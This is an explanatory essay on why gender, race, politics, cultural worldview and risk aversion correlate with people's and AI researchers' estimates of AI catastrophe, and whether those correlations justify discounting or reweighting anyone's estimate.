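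Voters' and researchers' levels of concern about catastrophe are difficult to compare. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought extinction likely. Few people would use "likely" for the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which suggests that a sizeable minority of voters are far more worried than the typical researcher. But the voters answered nearly three years later, after a great deal of progress in AI, and never had to choose a number. Some might have given 60%, and others 10% if they took "likely" to mean only that the danger was real.

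The public and researchers both seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In the UCL survey, researchers named malicious use or misuse far more often than existential risk or loss of control. But the Quinnipiac question was about harm to humanity, so people who chose human misuse could still have had extinction in mind.

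## Why might personal traits shape judgements of risk?

Gender, politics and trust predict how people rate many hazards besides AI. Most explanations for this come from research on older dangers such as nuclear power and pesticides. These explanations are about risk perception, and they apply less easily to estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, because someone can dread a danger and still think it improbable.

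### The white male effect

Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, found in a telephone survey of 1,512 Americans that white men tended to see less risk than others did, a pattern called the white male effect. Respondents rated the health risks of 25 hazards, including cigarettes, pesticides and nuclear waste, from 1 ("almost no health risk") to 4 ("high health risk"). White men averaged 2.8, white women and nonwhite men 3.1, and nonwhite women 3.3.

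Flynn and colleagues see this as evidence against biological explanations of the gender gap, such as the idea that women are more protective because they give birth. If biology caused the gap, nonwhite men and women should differ too, but they differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. The argument is weaker than it looks because nonwhite women still rated risks about 0.2 points higher than nonwhite men overall, compared with a gap of 0.3 among white people. With only 214 nonwhite respondents, the survey could have missed a real difference.

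The team then looked for which white men were responsible for the effect. They set white men aside, starting with the lowest scorer, until the remaining white men had the same average as everyone else. They had to set aside 246 of the 616, or 40%. A follow-up study, *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), puts the share at 30%.

This procedure would find such a group wherever there was a gap, because removing enough low scorers always closes it. So it doesn't show that these men are a distinct type. Their other characteristics are more informative:

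| Characteristic or opinion | Low-risk white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Politically conservative | 48.0% | 33.2% |
| College or postgraduate degree | 42.7% | 26.3% |
| Trust government and industry to manage the risks of technology | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| Trust the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 62.6% | 39.7% |
| Disagree that technological development is destroying nature | 56.9% | 32.8% |
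| Disagree that local residents should have the authority to close a badly run nuclear plant | 50.4% | 25.1% |

Conservatism, a favourable view of technology and trust in institutions tended to occur together, so they may not be separate influences on views of AI. Unlike these traits, age did not differ between the two groups.

These attitudes may not be specific to white men. "Everyone else" included 124 women and nonwhite men whose risk scores also fell within the subgroup's low range. If those 124 people were just as conservative and trusting, the table shows the attitudes of people who see little risk, whatever their race or gender.

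Flynn and colleagues suggest that white men see less risk because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from so much of it", while women and nonwhite men are more vulnerable and have less power. They acknowledge that their survey couldn't fully test this explanation. One of its results counts against it. The standardised coefficient for being a white man shrank only from 0.33 to 0.31 in absolute value after they controlled for income, education, politics, perceived control over health risks and several other traits. If advantage explained the effect, controlling for income and perceived control should have reduced it more.

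The risk judgements of men of Asian descent are also hard to explain by minority status. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2005) cites a study in which Taiwanese-American men rated health and technology risks about as low as white men did. This fits Bao's finding that Asian scientists were over-represented among AI's supporters, and it matters here because many AI researchers are Asian.

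The vulnerability explanation predicts that people who build and profit from AI will see less risk in it than people who have no say in how others use it on them. The gap should be widest for harms that fall unevenly, such as biased decisions, and narrower for extinction, which would kill both groups. Among the American public, women are more pessimistic than men about AI's effect on society but about equally concerned about extinction, which fits this pattern. In the NLP survey, minority researchers were much more willing than others to call a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible, which fits less well.

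### Danger and group values

Cultural cognition is the idea that people judge a hazard by what it means for the values of their group. A man whose status comes from running a business, for example, has a motive to reject the claim that industry is dangerous, because accepting it would invite regulation and blame. Kahan, Braman and colleagues argue in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007) that this motive explains the white male effect.

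The team's evidence comes from a survey of about 1,800 US adults, which its 2005 draft describes in detail. Respondents rated their agreement with 32 statements that formed two scales. The first runs from egalitarian to hierarchical and measures how far people accept differences of rank between groups. The second runs from solidarist to individualist and measures whether people think the community or the individual should meet a person's needs. The team split respondents at the middle of each scale, which gave four worldviews.

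The table shows average concern about nuclear power, global warming and pollution. Higher numbers mean more concern.

| Worldview | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.61 | 2.90 | 3.21 | 3.31 |
| Hierarchical solidarist | 2.80 | 3.07 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 3.10 | 3.28 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
| Egalitarian solidarist | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.34 |

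White men's concern varied more with their worldview than with anything else in the table. Black respondents' concern hardly varied with worldview, although very few of them were hierarchical individualists.

Almost half of white men (49%) were hierarchical individualists, compared with 31% of white women, but this difference accounts for only about a fifth of the gender gap. If white women had held the four worldviews in the same proportions as white men, their average would have fallen from 3.13 to about 3.07, still well above the men's 2.83. The rest of the gap is between men and women who share a worldview.

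Kahan and colleagues argue that groups that value hierarchy give men and women different roles, so a threat to industry threatens the men's status more. That would explain why the gap between white men and women in the draft was 0.29 points among hierarchical individualists and only 0.12 among egalitarian solidarists. The gap was also significant among hierarchical solidarists (0.27) and egalitarian individualists (0.18), so the draft's figures support only the claim that the white male effect is largest among hierarchical individualists. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan makes the stronger claim that there is no such effect among people with the other three worldviews. He attributes the effect to the extreme scepticism of white men who are hierarchical individualists, less than a sixth of the population.

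Worldviews are also hard to separate from ordinary politics. Adding the two worldview scales to a regression raised the variance explained from 21% to 27% and shrank the coefficient for conservatism from -0.19 to -0.06. One hierarchy statement was "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country", which many people would regard as a political opinion.

A better test of the theory is whether the same men sometimes worry more than everyone else. If they are protecting their status, they should be more worried than others about risks that regulation creates and private activities that threaten their values. Kahan reports this pattern in new survey data, and a general tendency of white men to see little risk would not produce it.

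For AI, the prediction depends on what people associate with the technology. If hierarchical individualists see AI as business innovation threatened by regulation, they should dismiss its dangers. Bao's conservative scientists, who saw less risk, fit this prediction. But *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that more conservative people saw more risk in using AI for medical diagnosis (standardised coefficient 0.14) and in driverless cars (0.22). They may have associated AI with machines taking over human roles rather than with governments restricting companies.

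Cultural cognition is compatible with either result, so it explains little unless researchers establish in advance what AI means to each group. An experiment could do that by describing the same danger with different remedies. *The Second National Risk and Culture Study*, based on surveys and experiments with some 5,000 Americans, presents this approach as a way to reduce conflict over global warming. Individualists like nuclear power, so they find the problem less threatening when nuclear power is presented as a solution. For AI, half of the participants could read that preventing extinction requires strict limits on companies, and the other half that it requires companies to invent better safeguards. If individualists gave a lower catastrophe estimate in the first case, the remedy would be affecting their view of the danger, since both halves would have the same evidence for it.

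### One feeling behind both risk and benefit

*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines "affect" as a feeling, conscious or not, that something is good or bad. Someone using the affect heuristic judges both risks and benefits by that feeling. A person who likes nuclear power will tend to call it useful and safe, and a person who dislikes it will tend to call it useless and dangerous. The most useful technologies are often risky, so there is no general reason to expect high benefit to go with low risk.

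In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) ran two experiments to test whether people's feelings about a technology shape how they judge its risks and benefits. In the first, some participants judged hazards under time pressure, which left less room for analysis. They tended more strongly than the others to rate the risk as low when they rated the benefit as high, and the reverse. In the second, participants read information meant to make them feel better or worse about a technology. For example, people who read that its benefits were high judged its risks as lower, though they had learned nothing new about the risks.

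The original estimate was imprecise, with a correlation of -0.74 and a confidence interval from -0.92 to -0.30. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship across three technologies. Together, these results are good evidence that people use the heuristic when they judge unfamiliar technologies quickly.

It predicts that AI researchers who like the technology will see large benefits, small risks and perhaps a low chance of catastrophe. Bao's survey is evidence against a strong version of this, because scientists' ratings of risk and benefit were almost unrelated. But PsyPost describes a comparison of AI experts and the public in which people in both groups who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. Benefits also counted about three times as much as risks in the experts' judgements of a scenario's overall value.

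These results could both be right because correlations between people differ from correlations between the things they rate. Suppose every researcher rates AI for cancer screening as useful and safe, and AI for automated killing as useless and dangerous. Risk and benefit will have a strong negative correlation across the two applications. But because the researchers all agree, their ratings don't help predict which of them sees more danger in AI as a whole. The correlation across applications also wouldn't need a heuristic to explain it, since cancer screening may really be both safer and more useful.

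Bao's scientists had also probably thought about the AI questions before they were asked, whereas the effect in the first experiment was strongest under time pressure. If the heuristic matters most in hurried judgements, it should influence researchers who have thought about extinction for years less than those who first consider it while filling in a survey.

Feelings may also influence how risky people think an outcome is without changing how likely they think it is. In another survey PsyPost describes, members of the public rated scenarios involving AI. Their ratings of how likely a scenario was had little or no correlation with their ratings of how risky or beneficial it was. For example, they considered criminal misuse of AI likely and undesirable. This result is a reason to be cautious about applying the affect heuristic to estimates of catastrophe, though most of the scenarios were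 far less extreme than extinction.

### Risk aversion

*Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) offers two explanations for the gender gap in attitudes to AI. One is general risk aversion, which is a preference for a certain outcome over a gamble with the same average result. The other is that AI threatens women's jobs more than men's.

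In a November 2023 survey, 3,049 people in the United States and Canada rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities (The Brighter Side of News, *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*). After adjustment for age, education and country, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. Both averages were below the midpoint of 5, so neither group agreed with the statement on average.

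The question also combined risks with benefits, so women could have scored higher because they expected more harm, less benefit or both. In open-ended answers, women were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what AI's benefits were (Northeastern Global News, *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, 2026). This resembles the pattern among researchers, where men and women differ more consistently on benefits than on harms.

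To measure risk aversion, the team offered a hypothetical choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. The average payout is the same either way:

0.5 × $2,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $1,000

Women chose guaranteed money over a gamble more often than men did. The gender gap in views of AI's risks appeared only among people who chose the guaranteed money.

If risk aversion alone caused the gap, men and women who gave the same answer to the lottery question should have rated AI as equally risky, but risk-averse women still saw more risk than risk-averse men. A single yes-or-no question puts slightly cautious people in the same group as very cautious ones, so risk aversion could still explain the difference if the women in that group were more cautious than the men. Risk aversion may instead matter more for people who have more to lose.

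#### Changing the odds

In the study's experiment, participants read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers randomly varied the stated chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. At 100%, men and women were about equally supportive. At 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98.

The researchers assigned the odds at random, so this is good evidence that worse odds reduce women's support more than men's. Magistro calls the cause "aversion to uncertainty", but a 30% chance of more jobs is both more uncertain and a worse prospect than a 100% chance. The variance of an outcome with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.21 at 30%. The outcome is therefore slightly less uncertain at 30% than at 50%, though much worse for workers. Women might have been reacting to the probable job losses instead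 of the uncertainty.

A cleaner experiment would keep the average outcome fixed, for example by comparing a company certain to add 10 jobs with one that had an even chance of adding 30 or losing 10. If women and men supported the first company equally but women supported the second less, women's dislike of uncertainty would be the likely reason.

#### Exposure to job loss

Women hold more of the clerical, administrative and service jobs that AI might automate, and fewer of the technical jobs it might create. Borwein and colleagues used education as a rough measure of exposure, assuming that graduates can adapt more easily. They also checked measures based on occupation. Less educated people of both sexes were more likely to think AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

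Exposure doesn't explain the whole gap either. Women saw more risk than men at the same level of education. They also saw more risk in jobs that AI was likely to complement and in jobs it was likely to automate, according to Fortune (2026). Among risk-averse people, men's views depended somewhat more on their own exposure than women's did.

Another survey found the opposite gender difference on jobs. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (2025), men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing workers, with averages of 2.95 and 2.83. Women were slightly more afraid of a "cybernetic revolt" (3.10 against 2.95), a fear much closer to that of AI catastrophe. Both differences are about an eighth of a standard deviation and barely statistically significant, and with nine kinds of anxiety tested, either could be due to chance. Still, these results give no support to the idea that women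 are warier of AI mainly because they fear for their jobs.

#### Disliking a gamble without changing the odds

Risk aversion should have little direct effect on catastrophe estimates, because it is a preference about outcomes and not a belief about how likely they are. Economists often represent it with a utility function, which gives the value a person places on each amount of money. Suppose someone values *x* dollars at √*x*. The guaranteed $1,000 is then worth √1,000, or 31.6. The gamble is worth

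0.5 × √2,000 + 0.5 × √0 = 22.4,

the same as a guaranteed $500. This person will refuse the gamble while fully accepting that the chance of winning is 50%.

Likewise, in the experiment with the company, everyone assigned to the 30% condition read the same odds, yet men and women differed in their support for adopting AI. Two researchers could also agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction but disagree about whether to build it. Their disagreement would show up in a survey question about whether the risks outweigh the benefits, but not in one about the probability of extinction.

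Risk aversion could still raise catastrophe estimates indirectly, if people exaggerate the probability of outcomes they dread or prefer to err on the side of warning others. None of the surveys that asked AI researchers for a probability of extinction has published results from a lottery question measuring risk aversion, though respondents could answer one in a few seconds. If risk-averse researchers were more likely to support a pause in AI development but gave the same estimates as others, differences in risk aversion would explain the disagreement over a pause better than differences in beliefs about the probability of extinction.

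### Does expertise remove these effects?

Experts on other hazards show some of the same patterns as the public. Flynn and colleagues cite a study of physical scientists in which women rated the risks of nuclear technologies higher than men did. Kahan and colleagues add that gender differences exist even among scientists who specialise in assessing risk. So a lack of scientific knowledge can't fully explain women's greater concern, although it could still explain part of the gender gap among the public.

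Feelings also seem to influence specialists' judgements of risk. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemicals from bad to good, then judged the risk from exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. At such low doses, the risks should all be close to zero and hardly depend on whether a toxicologist likes the chemical. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to judge the risk as higher for chemicals they rated as worse. The median correlation between the two ratings was -0.50.

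Some of that correlation may reflect knowledge. Toxicologists may dislike a chemical because they know it is unusually harmful, and some may believe that certain carcinogens have no completely safe dose. Even so, the correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes feelings irrelevant. Toxicologists can correct their impressions with laboratory tests and records of past poisonings, whereas AI researchers have no past human extinctions to learn from, so their feelings and values may influence their estimates more.

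Political differences are less consistent. Bao found them among AI scientists, but they didn't appear in the studies she cites of nanotechnology researchers' support for regulation and synthetic biologists' perceptions of risk. Personal traits evidently still influence experts' judgements, but which traits matter may depend on the field.

### Why the links look weaker among experts

A trait can affect experts' views as much as other people's and still correlate less strongly with them, because experts differ less on that trait. AI researchers, for example, are more alike in their politics than the general public. Statisticians can calculate how much this similarity weakens the correlation.

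Let *r* be the correlation between a trait and perceived risk in the whole population, and let *u* be the trait's standard deviation among experts divided by its standard deviation in the population. Suppose that each step of the trait changes perceived risk by the same amount in both groups, and that everything else affecting perceived risk varies as much among experts as among other people. The expected correlation among experts is then

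*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²).

If the correlation is 0.30 in the population, the trait explains 9% of the variance and other things explain 91%. Now suppose the trait varies only 60% as much among experts. Its contribution to the variance shrinks by a factor of 0.6², from 0.09 to 0.032, while the rest stays at 0.91. The trait therefore explains 0.032 / 0.942, or about 3.4%, of the variance among experts, and the correlation is

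0.6 × 0.30 / √(0.91 + 0.032) = 0.19.

The correlation has fallen by more than a third, although the trait affects each person's judgement just as much. It is also much harder to detect, because a survey needs about 225 people for an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.19, compared with about 85 for one of 0.30.

Gender varies less among AI researchers than in the general population. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no trait is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of people who have it. For gender, that is about 0.5 in the general population, where about half of people are women, and √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 among AI researchers, where about one in ten are women. If a gap in points between men and women produced a correlation of 0.30 among the public, the same gap would produce a correlation of only 0.19 among researchers.

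To test whether expertise reduces a trait's influence, a survey should therefore compare the trait's effect on risk ratings in points among experts and the public, not the correlations. For politics, it could ask the public Bao's questions and see whether one step towards conservatism lowers their risk ratings by more than the 0.2 points she found among scientists. If it did, expertise might be weakening the effect. If the drop was the same but the correlation was higher among the public, the likely reason would be the public's wider range of political views.

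The formula holds only if people don't choose their careers because of their views on AI's risks, which is doubtful. If women who fear AI stay out of the field, the women in it will be less worried than women in general, and the gender gap among researchers will be smaller even if studying AI never changed anyone's mind. AI safety, by contrast, attracts people who are already worried. If almost everyone in that field is very concerned, gender and politics will predict little about who gives a high estimate there, even if those traits strongly influenced who joined.

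## Are these correlations a reason to discount anyone's estimate?

Someone's gender or politics is rarely a good reason to adjust their estimate by much. The correlations are weak, and a difference between two groups doesn't show which is wrong. These traits could matter more for a survey's overall result if nearly everyone who answers it has the same background.

### How small the correlations are

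The variables in Bao's regression together explained 10.2% of the variance in AI scientists' risk perception. Political and science-related values added 4.6 percentage points, and attention to the news added 3.5. Perceived benefits, professional background, gender and age together accounted for the remaining 2.1.

Scientists who match on all of these traits therefore disagree almost as widely as scientists in general. The standard deviation among them is √(1 − 0.102), or about 95%, of the original. Catastrophe estimates had a standard deviation of 23 points in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. If the same traits predicted those estimates equally well, the standard deviation among people with identical traits would still be about 22 points.

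In the NLP survey, which measured agreement with statements, no trait correlated with any opinion above 0.25 in absolute value, so no trait accounted for more than about 6% of the variance in any opinion. Opinions predicted each other better than traits did. The strongest correlation between questions in different parts of the survey was 0.43, between the belief that private firms have too much influence and the belief that the field focuses too much on scale. That corresponds to about 18% of the variance.

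That comparison is slightly biased against the traits. Women made up a quarter of the sample, so the correlation between being a woman and agreeing with an evenly split statement could be no higher than about 0.58, even if every woman agreed. Two evenly split opinions can correlate at up to 1. But the observed correlations were far below either limit, and Michael and colleagues conclude that there is "more variation within demographics than between demographics".

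Knowing an NLP researcher's gender doesn't help predict whether they called a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. Most women disagreed that it was plausible, and so did most other respondents, so the best guess for everyone is "disagree", which is right 64% of the time. Knowing whether the researcher belonged to an under-represented minority would raise that to just under 66%.

None of this rules out a large bias in the average estimate. A trait can explain differences between respondents only if they differ on it. If everyone in a survey worked in technology and this made them all complacent, working in technology would explain none of the variation in their estimates, but every estimate would be too low.

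### The argument for discounting

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes a belief's causes from its grounds. He believes that his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory both causes his belief and gives him a reason to hold it. A researcher's gender or politics might influence their estimate of AI catastrophe, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do. If it does influence the estimate, the estimate partly reflects the person, and other people seem entitled to discount it.

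Critics often use this argument against people who warn of catastrophe. In her New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, called the fear of superintelligence a distraction. She wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were "affluent white men" and that "perhaps for them, the biggest threat" was a machine that could prey on humans (quoted in Boing Boing). She implied that they worry about superintelligence because they have little else to fear.

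Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes a related objection from Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. She said some arguments about existential risk imply we should "wait until the people who are most privileged now" are in danger before taking a risk seriously. Her objection is about whose suffering counts, so someone could accept it and still give a high probability of extinction.

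Other critics look at where the concern comes from. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, part of a series about eugenics, tells readers to "look under the hood" when someone talks about existential risk from AGI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers distrust the AI Impacts survey because organisations that promote effective altruism have helped fund it. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, told the magazine that such criticism is "probably hard to head off". She noted that she had written a detailed case against the idea that AI will cause extinction.

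The same kind of argument can also be used against people who see little danger. The Sociable complains that women such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had warned about AI for years, but nobody listened "until the White Guys were worried". Flynn and colleagues explain the white male effect by saying that white men see less risk because they control and profit from so much technology. Readers could use that explanation to discount reassurance from white men.

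Bao suggests two reasons why some AI scientists see high benefits and low risks. They may mainly notice the promise of their own work, or they may be confident they can deal with the risks. The first would be a reason to discount their opinion. Their confidence might be one too, but it might also come from knowing how to fix the problems.

Dame Magazine's *The Well Actually* (2023) gives another account, that white men are "particularly susceptible to the conceit" of AI. If true, this would be a reason to discount belief in AI's power, both among enthusiasts and among people who fear superintelligence.

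So critics have used being a white man to explain fear of AI, complacency about it and gullibility about what it can do. Because it can explain any of these opinions, it isn't a good reason to reject one of them. Crawford's version is also hard to reconcile with the NLP survey, in which women and minorities were more likely than others to call a catastrophe plausible. She may well have been right about whose voices were loudest, but discounting the views of white men in that survey would make the field look more worried.

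### Which group is wrong?

A gap between two groups doesn't show where the error is. Let *t* be the estimate that the evidence supports, and let *a* and *b* be the average errors of women and men. Their average estimates are then

women's average = *t* + *a*

men's average = *t* + *b*.

The gap between two groups' average estimates shows how much their errors differ, but not how large either error is. Discounting only the higher average because of the gap therefore assumes that the lower one is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that women averaged 8% and men 5%. If the evidence supports 5%, the women's average is three points too high. If it supports 8%, the men's is three points too low, and if it supports 20%, both are too low.

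A trait such as gender may also bring relevant experience. In a survey of NLP researchers, 77% of women and 58% of men agreed that keeping authors anonymous during peer review was worth restricting early publication. Michael and colleagues, who ran the survey, suggest that concern about discrimination, or experience of it, might explain the difference. A woman who has seen reviewers treat women's papers unfairly has evidence of the bias that anonymity is meant to prevent, so it would be a mistake to discount her opinion because her gender influenced it.

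Something similar may be true of AI and jobs. Borwein and colleagues think women are more sceptical of AI partly because they are more exposed to job loss. Women make up about a quarter of the global technology workforce and less than a fifth of its senior leaders, according to figures in Northeastern Global News, and the researchers argue that advances in AI could therefore widen the gender pay gap. If they are right, women who expect less from AI than men do may be accurately forecasting how it will affect their own lives.

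This defence is weaker for extinction, which would kill everyone and which nobody has experienced. But experience of how companies and regulators handle complaints about biased software is some evidence of how they would handle a more dangerous failure. That evidence helps in estimating the chance that institutions fail to act, which is one part of a catastrophe estimate, but it is hardly relevant to whether engineers can make a very capable system safe.

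Reading the news may also give scientists information relevant to their estimates. News reading added 3.5 points in Bao's regression, some of which could come from scientists learning about real AI failures and some from alarming coverage. Values, gender and age, the predictors critics usually have in mind, together added 5.2 points.

The most common reply is that an argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it. If a wealthy man argues that AI companies can't control which goals their systems learn, his wealth doesn't affect whether his premises are true. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that some questions in the AI Impacts survey told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. The strength of that objection doesn't depend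 on who funded the survey.

Respondents gave AI Impacts a number and didn't have to defend it, and Dietterich doubts that most of them did a careful risk analysis. Someone who relies on a number given without an argument is relying on the judgement of the person who gave it, so facts about that person matter. The most useful facts concern how they reached the number, such as whether they had studied the question or were repeating a colleague's figure. Gender and politics are poor substitutes for this information.

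### When should people doubt their own beliefs?

Philosophers have mostly asked what people should do when they discover such an influence on themselves. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Its main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later realised that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, though they knew the same arguments.

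Some philosophers think Cohen's worry was unfounded. Ronald Dworkin held that people with good reasons for a belief can consider themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even proof that someone had hypnotised them into a belief.

She describes an experiment in which you read data about pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they showed half of the participants hidden images that made them misread the data, but they won't say whether you were one of them. You can't dismiss this by reasoning that, because pet therapy works and you believe it works, you must have been in the half that wasn't shown the images. You now have evidence of a 50% chance that your judgement was faulty, so you should become less confident.

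Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. White had rejected a stricter rule, under which people must revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable. He objected that almost no belief would survive, since nobody can show that their reasoning works without using some of it. Vavova's rule avoids this problem because it doesn't require people to revise a belief merely because they could be wrong.

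Her rule gives AI researchers some reason for doubt. She thinks Cohen should have become less confident, because he considered the two universities equally good and at least one group of graduates had to be wrong. A researcher who considers men and women equally good judges of AI is in a similar position, though the correlation between gender and estimates is much weaker.

The NLP figures allow a rough comparison with the pet therapy experiment. Of every 100 women who took a side, 46 called a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible, but only about 33 would have done so if they had answered like everyone else. Suppose that gender caused the whole difference and never made a woman less likely to agree. Then 13 of the 46 agreed because they were women, and a woman who agreed has a

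13 / 46 = 28%

chance of being one of them, compared with the 50% in Vavova's example. The doubt applies to the other side too. About 67 of every 100 other respondents disagreed, and 13 of them would have agreed if they had answered like women, which is 19%. The survey is too small to make either figure precise. The influence also needn't have been a harmful one, since some of those 13 women may have drawn on relevant experience.

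The revision to catastrophe estimates would usually be small. Bao's results suggest a gap of perhaps 2 to 4 points between typical liberal and conservative researchers, if politics affects these estimates at all. A liberal who decided that both groups were equally reliable might move halfway towards the conservatives' average, a change of 1 or 2 points, and a conservative who decided the same would move equally far in the other direction.

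White and Vavova disagree about whether learning what caused a belief gives any reason to doubt it beyond the fact that other people reject it. According to Vavova, White thinks Cohen's worry is really about disagreement: he should be troubled because equally capable people reached the opposite conclusion. If White is right, the correlations in this field add almost nothing to what researchers already know, which is that informed colleagues' estimates range from nearly zero to 99%. Vavova replies that learning the causes of beliefs can reveal systematic errors, including ones that everybody shares. On her view, a bias common to all AI researchers would be a reason for doubt even if they all gave the same estimate.

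Some philosophers also think that a single body of evidence can support more than one rational conclusion. That seems plausible for extinction, because forecasters have no past cases to guide their choice of starting point. One may start from how slowly the world usually changes, and another from how often a more capable species has displaced a less capable one. Even if politics affects that choice, neither forecaster is necessarily irrational. Vavova replies that people can still break their own standards. For example, a forecaster who distrusts long chains of reasoning should ask whether they also distrust long chains that lead to reassuring conclusions.

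Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that in unclear cases an irrelevant influence on a belief can be a reason to investigate it further without being a reason to abandon it. This seems the most sensible response to a weak correlation. For example, a researcher whose colleagues all share their politics could read the best argument from someone with different politics, and change their estimate only if the argument is good.

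### Reweighting the answers

Some people would correct for these influences by adjusting the survey instead of individual opinions. If women are scarce among the respondents, each woman's answer can count for more. Taking women as a quarter of the NLP respondents, the published figures of 36% overall and 46% among women give the share of everyone else, *x*, who called a catastrophe plausible:

0.25 × 46 + 0.75*x* = 36, so *x* = 32.7.

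Giving the two groups equal weight would produce

(46 + 32.7) / 2 = 39.3.

Women were 81 of the 327 respondents, or 24.8%, so the results still round to 33% and 39%. Equal weighting raises the overall figure by about three points, which is less than the margin of error of about five points on the original 36%. The reweighted figure has a slightly wider margin, about six points, because half its weight comes from only 81 people.

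The same adjustment has a larger effect on expectations of benefit. McClain and colleagues found that 47% of AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, including 53% of the men and 30% of the women. Weighting men and women equally would lower the total to about 42%. This question is about attitudes, so a catastrophe estimate might not move as much.

Whether to reweight the figure depends on its purpose. If the aim is to describe what NLP researchers think, the weights should match the make-up of the field rather than count men and women equally. The survey's gender balance was already close to that of a conference held by the field's professional association, so it needs little correction.

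Region is different, because Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the association's members. Take the statement that a model trained only on text could understand language. Michael and colleagues found that 51% of respondents agreed with it, including 61% of Americans. This implies about 37% for everyone else. Using the association's proportions instead gives

0.35 × 61 + 0.65 × 37.2 = 45.5,

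which turns a narrow majority into a minority. Even this correction is rough. Researchers from Asia and the Pacific were 8% of respondents and 26% of members, and the calculation lets the other non-Americans, mostly Europeans, speak for them.

Nobody has reliable figures for the demographic makeup of AI experts in general, so McClain and colleagues left the experts' answers unweighted, although they weighted the public's answers to match the US adult population. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, the researcher Brian Kennedy says that the results represent only the experts who responded. The team deliberately included meetings for groups that are scarce in the field, but without reliable figures there is no way to tell whether women are over-represented or under-represented among its experts.

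An estimate of the actual risk would ideally give the most weight to the most accurate people, but nobody knows who they are when the question is about extinction. Giving men and women equal weight as groups would roughly match the population, but that is no reason to expect a more accurate average.

There is still one good argument for equal weights. Suppose men and women each have a bias that they share with others of their gender, that the two biases are unrelated, and that both are typically of size *σ*. With women as a quarter of the sample, the typical bias in the average is

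√(0.25² + 0.75²) × *σ* = 0.79*σ*.

With equal weights it is 0.71*σ*, about a tenth smaller, because the two biases cancel out more often. But men and women in AI have similar training and read the same papers, so they probably share much of their bias, which reweighting can't remove.

A government deciding how much risk to accept has a better reason to give women and men equal weight, because how much danger people should tolerate in return for better medicine is partly a question of values. Those who would bear the danger have a claim to be heard whether or not they are experts. But asking the public directly would make more sense than reweighting a sample of researchers to resemble the public.

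Reweighting also can't add people whom a survey never invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She was invited but didn't respond, and she suspects that those who do respond are more junior or keener to make their views known. Giving more weight to the women who answered would not correct for this if they, too, were unusually keen to be heard. AI Impacts could invite researchers from the ethics conferences and check whether their estimates differ.
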